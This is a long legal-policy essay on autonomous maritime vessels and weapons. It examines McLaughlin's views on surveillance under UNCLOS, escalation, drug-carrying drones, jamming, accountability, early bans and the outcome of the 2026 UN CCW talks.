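Australia unveiled its Ghost Shark prototype in 2024. Chen describes it as an autonomous undersea vehicle for long-range, stealthy surveillance and strike missions, which the defence department developed with the Australian arm of the American company Anduril. Such vehicles need some autonomy because control signals are unreliable underwater. Furgolle (2026) thinks the move from automation to real autonomy underwater is "still in its infancy". McLaughlin's 2025 chapter covers the surveillance rules for such long-range vehicles.

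In 2014 McLaughlin used the 12-mile line to show that a legal limit can also be a source of power. Foreign intelligence collectors must stay outside the line, but they may operate just beyond it, and he calls their right to do so at 12.1 miles "unimpeachable".

Under Article 19 of UNCLOS, passage through the territorial sea stops being innocent if a ship collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security. Chen reports that some writers allow sensors that a vessel needs to navigate safely, and require the coastal state to show harm. Others say that gathering information against the coastal state has nothing to do with passage. Uncrewed vessels intensify this dispute because they keep a lookout by recording their surroundings, and often send the recording to a naval base at home. The equipment that satisfies the COLREGs can therefore also be used to spy. Whether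 a vessel's recording counts as spying may depend on what the base does with the data, which the coastal state cannot see.

China and several other coastal states dispute that foreign navies have a general right to conduct surveillance in the exclusive economic zone, beyond 12 miles. The United States and many other maritime powers treat such surveillance as part of the freedom of navigation. According to Chen, they reason that UNCLOS restricts intelligence gathering in the territorial sea but has no matching rule for the economic zone. The Chinese think tank SCSPI relies on Article 258, which subjects research equipment to the same conditions as marine scientific research. In the economic zone, those conditions generally include the coastal state's consent.

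The American position is stronger for ordinary spying, because Article 258 is about research and spying with a listening device is not research. It is weaker for gliders like the one China seized in 2016, because oceanographers use their readings for science, navies use the same readings to find submarines, and the coastal state cannot tell from the instrument which use is intended. The law is therefore less settled than "unimpeachable" suggests, though the word fits the view of McLaughlin and the major Western navies.

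### Sinking a submarine with nobody aboard

McLaughlin begins his argument about escalation with a crewed submarine that a coastal state detects submerged in what it considers its territorial sea. The submarine's state draws the baselines differently and believes the submarine is outside the territorial sea. He says this was the situation in 1992, when USS Baton Rouge collided with a Russian submarine. If the coastal state attacks, sailors may die, and their government may claim self-defence.

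McLaughlin cites the International Court of Justice's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment for the view that an attack on a warship can readily count as an "armed attack", which triggers the right of self-defence. The court was more guarded, saying it did not exclude the possibility that the mining of a single military vessel might be enough.

McLaughlin then supposes the submarine is uncrewed. The intrusion is just as offensive to the coastal state, which may still want to destroy the vessel. But the owner would lose only equipment, and its public would have no deaths to avenge. He compares this with the sinking of the South Korean corvette Cheonan by a North Korean torpedo on 26 March 2010, which killed 46 people. South Korea showed restraint, but McLaughlin thinks wider fighting came close, and that sinking an uncrewed vessel would have been far less likely to cause it.

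McLaughlin concedes that states may attack uncrewed vessels more often. If incidents become ten times as common, the total danger of war falls only if each incident is less than a tenth as likely to cause one. He gives good reasons to expect each incident to be less dangerous, but no reason to think this would outweigh the increase in incidents.

The best-known test involved an aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, which Iran said was in its airspace and the United States said was in international airspace. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His reasoning, during a crisis, was almost exactly McLaughlin's. The incident also showed the danger of such losses, since shooting down an uncrewed aircraft brought the two countries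 within minutes of a strike.

Reynolds and Nasu list several milder cases. Russia jammed American drones over Syria and the Black Sea, Iran said it had captured one by electronic means, and in July 2019 an American ship brought down an Iranian drone by jamming it. Nobody alleged that any of these incidents involved an unlawful use of force. At sea, The Strategist notes that China apparently did not protest when Indonesia kept a glider believed to be Chinese, although it does protest when foreign states detain its fishing boats. China may have cared little about the glider or preferred not to admit owning it.

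In all these cases, the side that acted knew it was dealing with a machine. McLaughlin's example assumes the same knowledge, which is harder to get underwater. A navy that gets used to sinking submerged drones may sink a crewed submarine by mistake. States have been careful with crewed intruders. The Cambridge Blog, for example, treats Sweden's response to a Soviet submarine that ran aground on its coast in 1981, which allowed low-power depth charges, as a benchmark for lawful force. A coastal state may be less careful with a vessel it believes is uncrewed.

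A state could also make the opposite mistake. Chen points out that these vehicles are easy to convert into weapons, so a state that finds one near a port may have to assume it is armed. Chen also argues that they invite abuse because using them carries little political risk and it is hard to prove who sent them. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Autonomous Ghosts are Reshaping Irregular Warfare and Maritime Security* warns that damage to seabed infrastructure could lead to open conflict because it is unclear what counts as an act of war. McLaughlin's argument holds up fairly well for the loss of a single surveillance drone, but it does not show that widespread use of such drones would make the sea safer.

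### Chasing and boarding

Police work at sea usually ends with officers boarding a ship. Hot pursuit, which McLaughlin expressly did not address in 2014, lets a state chase a foreign ship beyond its waters if it has good reason to believe the ship broke its laws while in them. Article 111 of UNCLOS requires an uninterrupted chase and a signal to stop that the other ship can see or hear. Warships and other government ships with clear markings and authority may carry out the pursuit. An uncrewed police vessel could therefore qualify without being a warship, provided it legally counts as a ship, and it could give the signal with lights and a loudspeaker.

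A drone can find and follow a suspect ship, but it cannot easily examine papers, search the hold or arrest suspects, so for now people have to do those things. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, on the right to visit suspicious ships, also refers to a boat "under the command of an officer".

A drone could also carry a gun, and in their 2020 article Klein, Guilfoyle, Karim and McLaughlin worry that the ability to use force remotely may tempt decision makers to use it. This concern qualifies McLaughlin's escalation argument, because having no crew aboard reduces the risk of using force as well as the harm from being attacked. The law should make remote officers more restrained, since force must be a last resort in policing at sea and they cannot justify it by saying that a smuggler's boat was about to ram them.

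### Drug-carrying drones

In 2022 Spanish police seized underwater drones that could each carry about 200 kilograms of drugs. In UNSW's *Our laws aren't ready for ‘narco-drones’ in drug trafficking*, Klein and McLaughlin used the case to examine Australian law. Under that law, a crime occurs when a "person transports the substance", but the law does not mention someone who is absent during the journey. A remote operator may not be in "possession" of the drugs either.

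Klein and McLaughlin suggest that prosecutors might charge the operator with aiding and abetting. The charge fits awkwardly because aiding a crime normally requires another person who commits it. A designer's liability is even harder to establish, particularly if the designer did not know what customers would do with the vehicle.

Jurisdiction is another problem. In one hypothetical, a Russian in Belarus steers a drone carrying drugs from Myanmar to Australia. Australia does not usually criminalise what foreigners do in other countries, so it may need a new legal basis for prosecuting him. International law does not forbid sinking the drone, but Australia may need new legislation to do so. Its Maritime Powers Act allows officials to dispose of vessels at sea only in certain circumstances, which may not include destroying a drone when they do not plan to investigate or collect evidence.

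Their longer article, *Maritime autonomous vehicles and drug trafficking by sea*, also recommends law reform. This looks like a departure from McLaughlin's usual preference for general principles, but it is justified because people must be able to know in advance what is forbidden, and courts should not stretch an offence to cover conduct its words leave out. A prosecutor cannot read the word "transports" as flexibly as a commander can apply a broad duty of precaution to a new weapon.

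### When a ship may jam a drone

If the suspect vessel is uncrewed, a boarding party may have nobody to question and no deck to stand on. Reynolds and Nasu consider how a ship can instead act electronically, by jamming the drone's control signal, feeding it false position data to change its course, or probing its systems to find out who owns it.

Their argument about the high seas rests on the duty of "due regard" for other users. A drone that forces another ship to manoeuvre for safety probably breaches this duty, whether the cause is malice or a software fault. The ship's state may then jam the drone as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits to make another state stop its wrongdoing. It must normally warn the drone's state first, unless the matter is urgent. But countermeasures are available only against a responsible state, and a ship is most likely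 to want to jam a drone it cannot identify.

Reynolds and Nasu also treat electronic probing as a modern form of the right of visit, with compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded. They say the right rests on safety, but the grounds listed in Article 110 are piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting and doubts about nationality, not dangerous manoeuvring. A drone may have a valid nationality even if it fails to answer the radio.

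A coastal state has more freedom in its territorial sea, where it may take "necessary steps" against passage that is not innocent. Reynolds and Nasu expect it to call the drone first and give the operator a chance to explain. If nobody answers, the state could redirect the drone to a port for inspection. If the drone is a warship, the state may only require it to leave, and they consider it debatable whether the state may lawfully jam it to make it do so.

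In their view, ordinary jamming is not a use of force, but a laser that severely damages the vessel could be, in which case a state acting outside the territorial sea would need to show self-defence. They reject drawing the line at damage that needs physical repair, because nobody can check the damage without recovering the drone. They would also rule out using barrage jamming, which floods a wide band of frequencies, against a drone that is interfering with coastal radar, because the jamming could disable other ships' communications and navigation and cause a collision.

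Even narrow jamming carries some of that risk. Reynolds and Nasu note that many small aerial drones turn back when they lose contact with their operator, but some may malfunction and crash into the sea. A surface vessel that is not programmed to turn back and cannot avoid collisions by itself would drift or hold its course through the traffic.

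## His case against an early ban on autonomous weapons

McLaughlin trusts the existing rules for lookouts, passage and surveillance because he thinks, more broadly, that general principles are enough for now. In his 2014 chapter he illustrates this view with the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan. A lawyer has to ask the same questions about a drone strike as about a special forces sniper in the hills: whether the law of armed conflict or the law on policing applies, what status the shooter has, whether the attack violated Pakistan's territory, and whether the attackers properly identified the target.

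McLaughlin claims only that the law has no large gap now. He calls it indefensible to say that the law is complete, because nobody knows what new capabilities will appear or what the public will demand.

The thesis depends on there being a traceable path of control over the weapon and responsibility for using it, and on lawyers recognising that people and machines make mistakes. Responsibility can be traceable without there being anyone to convict, because a navy may be able to show exactly who approved, programmed and launched a vessel even if none of them committed a crime.

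The law of armed conflict already allows for honest mistakes, so McLaughlin's case depends almost entirely on the condition about control. He does not say how close the control has to be. An officer who sends a vessel out for three months with a list of target types has a traceable link to whatever it sinks in the tenth week, but little say in what that is.

### The missile and the refugee truck

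McLaughlin imagines an autonomous surface vessel that mistakes a truck full of refugees ashore for a military vehicle and fires missiles at it without anyone pressing a button. He looks for responsibility in the decisions people made before and after the attack.

Before the vessel enters service, its state must carry out a weapons review. The reviewers use test data to judge whether the vessel can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and whether it would cause disproportionate harm where the navy expects to use it. If the vessel later behaves in ways they did not anticipate, they must review it again.

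Legal review is a real safeguard, but it is hard to apply to software. In 2021 McLaughlin asked which "bits" of an autonomous weapon system a state should review. A camera, a classifier and a missile might each pass while the combination fails, and a software update can change how they behave together. States are still working out how to conduct these reviews. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises an expert meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025 to improve state practice, after earlier meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024.

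The next decision belongs to the commander, who has to verify the target, choose the least harmful feasible means, and answer for that choice. McLaughlin thinks the commander has to consider the vessel's record. If it has distinguished lawful from unlawful targets better than a crewed system in similar circumstances, that counts in its favour, and if it has done worse, that weighs heavily against it.

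A record from similar circumstances is hard to find. Correctly identifying a thousand trucks on a military road does not establish how a vessel will perform on a road full of refugees, and a new type of vessel has no combat record. The commander may also have verified only a category, such as "military trucks in this area", hours before the vessel selects a particular truck. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, which is difficult if no person is watching and the vessel has already misidentified the target.

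After the strike, the commander has a duty to inquire and to change how the force uses the vessel. McLaughlin says that command responsibility becomes possible once a navy has investigated the first such incident and learned from it. But command responsibility normally makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime. If a commander sends out a vessel with a known fault, it would be simpler to charge the commander for that decision. This part of the argument also helps the people in the second truck more than those in the first.

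### When there is nobody to convict

Critics object that an autonomous weapon could kill civilians without anyone being criminally liable. McLaughlin replies that this already happens. Bad data, a reasonable error of judgment and a faulty part can combine to cause deaths that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and under existing law there is sometimes no culprit. If people deliberately blur responsibility to escape punishment, prosecutors can still use conspiracy, complicity, or aiding and abetting. He adds that no court has yet divided responsibility among designers, data enterers, analysts and commanders, but this does not mean that a court could not.

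That is a reply to anyone who thinks the problem is new, but not to the worry that autonomy will make a rare result routine. Suppose a system mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, and a campaign exposes 20,000 civilian vehicles to it. About 20 wrongful attacks are then predictable even if everyone follows the procedures. An investigator may find that a pilot who made a mistake was reckless, but may find that the system performed as expected in each of these 20 attacks.

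The same arithmetic also supports McLaughlin's case, though. Once a navy has measured the error rate, its commanders can no longer call the deaths unforeseeable and must weigh them before an attack. If crewed systems would have killed 40 people, the autonomous weapon may even be the lawful choice. Accountability is weakest when nobody knows the error rate, or when the navy measured it in a place unlike the one where it uses the weapon.

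Criminal law is also narrower than the rules on precautions. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers dispute when recklessness is enough. A commander who takes a risk with a poorly understood vessel may therefore breach the duty to take precautions without committing a war crime.

The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. This fits McLaughlin's first condition, which does not require anyone to be criminally liable. But compensation does not punish or deter the officer who made the decision. According to bdnews24 (2026), Ambassador in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN's expert talks, described the concern in much the same way, saying that some states want new rules because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

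### Bullets, weather and respect for the law

McLaughlin's main historical warning is the 1899 agreement between states not to use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, which was made with the British dum-dum bullet in mind. Many police forces now prefer related rounds because they stop an attacker quickly and tend to stay in the body instead of passing through and hitting a bystander. Armed forces may not use them against an enemy for the same purpose. McLaughlin blames this difference on a rule that depends on a technical description, and thinks the general ban on causing unnecessary suffering might have worked better.

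He fears a similar result if states ban autonomous weapons because of today's error rates. An uncrewed aircraft can already watch a target for hours and wait until civilians have left, whereas a crewed one may have to attack before its fuel runs low. He considers it defensible if better machines kill more fighters but fewer civilians.

The bullet analogy is weaker than it looks. Police usually fire pistols at short range, while a soldier's rifle bullet carries far more energy and can do much worse damage if it expands. The 1899 rule was meant to spare soldiers needless suffering, so the added risk to bystanders is a drawback of the rule but does not show that it failed. The rule is also less technical than McLaughlin suggests, since it defines the banned bullets mainly by what they do inside a body and mentions their construction only as an example.

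His other precedent is the 1977 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon. In 2014 he cited it only as a rare case in which the law came before the technology. By 2021 he was using it as a warning, telling his audience that the technology had still not arrived and that many now see the treaty as an attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to distract other states from nuclear disarmament.

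But American forces had already seeded clouds over enemy supply routes during the Vietnam War, so a crude form of weather warfare did exist. Simple autonomous weapons also exist, as he acknowledges in his slides. A ban on a weapon that never becomes useful does little harm. Diplomats may have wasted their time on the treaty, but it is not evidence that early bans are harmful.

A better comparison is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. States banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had used them widely, but still allowed range-finding and other military lasers. An early ban can work if it is narrow, although a blinding laser is much easier to define than a degree of autonomy.

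Third, McLaughlin worries that a ban would damage respect for the law of armed conflict in general. Compliance is already poor, he says, and governments and soldiers may dismiss a body of law that forbids machines they consider useful, especially machines that keep their own children out of danger. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. Without a ban, people may also lose respect for a law that has no clear answer when a machine kills civilians.

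In his 2014 chapter, McLaughlin makes the more practical warning that negotiating a new rule can weaken the principle it replaces, or cause so much disagreement that opportunists exploit the gaps.

All these arguments are strongest against a complete ban, which most governments in the UN talks are not asking for. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 42 countries, supports a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), by the Australian campaign group SafeGround, reports that the Red Cross also wants a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations. In May 2021, a month after McLaughlin's talk, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people,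 and limiting where, for how long and against what targets armed forces may use the rest. Such a treaty could still allow an anti-ship weapon that was good at telling lawful targets from other vessels.

Human Rights Watch (2024) objects to waiting itself. It notes that Australia has called legal rules "premature" for a decade, and argues that voluntary measures "provide no restraint". This is also a fair complaint about McLaughlin's approach, because he wants experience before rules but does not say how much would be enough. A government that never wants rules can therefore use his argument indefinitely.

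### Human control or the ability to distinguish

McLaughlin wrote in his 2019 essay that governments reluctant to make treaties would have to "make do" with existing law. He considered this the best path because each successful application shows that the law still works. He also called the focus on meaningful human control "detrimental to progress" in understanding how the law can incorporate autonomy.

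McLaughlin does not explain why in the essay, but the 2021 talk suggests a reason. He said in the talk that the key legal question for future regulation is whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from combatants, not whether a human has meaningful control of it. He allowed that the ethical question might be different.

McLaughlin has a point, because a person in control can still attack the wrong target. But distinguishing military from civilian targets is not enough. A machine could identify every vehicle correctly and still destroy a military truck in a crowded market, where the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Somebody has to judge whether the expected deaths are excessive and be able to stop the attack. His first condition also requires a traceable path of control, so advocates of human control can reasonably say they are trying to specify what he left vague.

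Australia has tried to specify human control differently. One of McLaughlin's slides listed the "system of control" that its government presented to the UN talks in 2019. It describes control as a series of checks over a weapon's whole life, from design, testing and training to rules of engagement and evaluation after use. This suits his account of the refugee truck, since it places human responsibility at many points, not just the moment of firing. It also has the same weakness, because each check can be sound while nobody is in a position to notice the refugees.

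The talk compared three approaches to regulation:

- Apply existing law through general principles, interpretation and analogy. McLaughlin suggested, with a question mark, that this was the Australian approach.
- Make rules for particular areas now and widen them as the technology develops. States might begin by "banning the Terminator" and meanwhile watch how civil courts deal with driverless cars and automated decisions in finance.
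- Ban all fully autonomous weapons before anyone develops them further. He doubted that states had the appetite to negotiate this.

McLaughlin thought that people mostly fear a fully autonomous weapon in a city full of civilians, and he suggested prohibiting such weapons in particular settings instead of banning them completely. States could first test rules at sea and in air combat, where there are fewer civilians and the targets are large objects.

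This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because a ban limited to certain settings is still a new rule. The rule would also have to depend on where the target is. The vessel in his refugee example is at sea but its victims are on land, so a rule that permitted autonomous weapons "at sea" would allow the attack he used to illustrate the problem.

### Fishing boats, liners and survivors

McLaughlin thinks a database of all known vessel targets, combined with suitable sensors, might largely solve the problem of distinction at sea. A passenger liner does not look like a warship. If an enemy turns the liner into a troop transport, it becomes a lawful target. Because the number of ships is limited, someone can update the database to reflect the change.

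This argument is convincing for a frigate or a submarine on the open ocean, where there are no homes and large warships have distinctive shapes and sounds. It is much less convincing near a coast. The world has millions of fishing boats, most of them small, and no navy has a sensor profile for each. Small coastal fishing boats have special protection in war. They lose it if they help an enemy, for example by reporting the movements of warships, but a boat doing this can look exactly like one that is only fishing nearby.

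Converted merchant ships cause a related problem. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain used the liner Canberra as a troopship and the cruise ship Uganda as a hospital ship. After the fighting, Uganda stopped being a hospital ship and carried troops. White paint and red crosses help a sensor to recognise a hospital ship, but a ship that has taken soldiers aboard without announcing it may look unchanged. The database therefore depends on current intelligence, and an uncrewed vessel that has been out of contact for a week may be using an outdated list.

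Even a perfect list of ships would not show when an attack has to stop. Attacking an enemy warship becomes unlawful once its crew surrenders, although it is still the same ship. A weapon would have to recognise surrender from a lowered flag, a radio message or sailors taking to the lifeboats, and cope with enemies who pretend to surrender. In his slides, McLaughlin treats distinction mainly as a matter of identifying objects and leaves out surrender.

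Sailors in the water are no longer lawful targets, and after each engagement the parties must take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked. An uncrewed vessel may have no room for survivors and nobody to pull them aboard. Submarines have had a similar difficulty for a century, so the difficulty does not make uncrewed attacks unlawful. The vessel could report the survivors' position or drop a raft, but its owner has to plan for that before sending it out.

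Autonomous weapons are still easier to test at sea than in a city. But McLaughlin's reasoning is weakest for crowded coastal waters and straits, where navies might most want to use them.

### Whether AI has reached his frontier

McLaughlin expects existing law to reach a limit eventually, probably because of advanced AI. In 2019 he described that limit as an advance in AI big enough to make analogies with older technology fail, and in 2021 as the point at which the law has no rules for the technology because its concepts cannot account for it. The analysis below applies his tests to the AI of 2026, and its conclusion is not his.

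Since 2019, AI has made an advance of the size he had in mind then. AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks that no machine could manage at the time, and armed forces are using AI in combat. bdnews24 reports the use of AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, and Iran and the Gulf. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

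The law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and those duties still apply when they use an autonomous weapon. A boat that recognises a type of warship and steers into it is not very different in law from a smart mine.

The analogies fit much less well if a commander gives a general-purpose AI system a broad aim and lets it choose the targets, the timing and the weapons. If the system counts as a weapon, its reviewers have to assume that it will behave in war as it did in tests, which is a poor assumption for a system that responds flexibly to new instructions and surroundings. Treating it as something like a junior officer is also a problem, because nobody can discipline it or put it on trial. The commander still has to take precautions, but neither analogy gives much guidance on how much checking is enough. For systems like this, McLaughlin's second approach, making specific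 rules now, looks better than his first.

### The UN talks and Australia's position

Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the ICRC definition that McLaughlin recommended in 2021. It also proposes "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

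By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and 130 had at some time supported a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The head of the Red Cross had called for binding rules the month before, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was enough. Türkiye told the group that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript. If so, the wording would change the law less than McLaughlin fears or its supporters hope.

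The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and an expert group will report back in 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 in the morning a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. Under an earlier draft, the instrument would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

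Stanciuc reports that the United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

McLaughlin's 2019 forecast about treaties has held up well, although only a few powerful states were reluctant, and they prevailed because the talks required consensus. His warning that negotiation can dilute a rule was also partly right. The talks produced a weak text, but it leaves attackers' existing duties in place. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW. A group of willing states banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, after the war in Lebanon that McLaughlin used as his example of a galvanising event.

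Australia has opposed that route. In May 2025 it delivered a joint statement for itself and 20 other countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, saying that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Two years earlier Australia had told the General Assembly that the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument. SafeGround reported in April 2025 that Australia still insisted new law was not required.

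Australia's *Working paper* (November 2025) is milder. In it, Australia says the CCW is "equipped to address new weapons technologies", promises to work for a successful outcome from the expert group, and condemns the obstruction that cut that year's meeting to one day. The paper does not ask for a binding treaty or rule one out.
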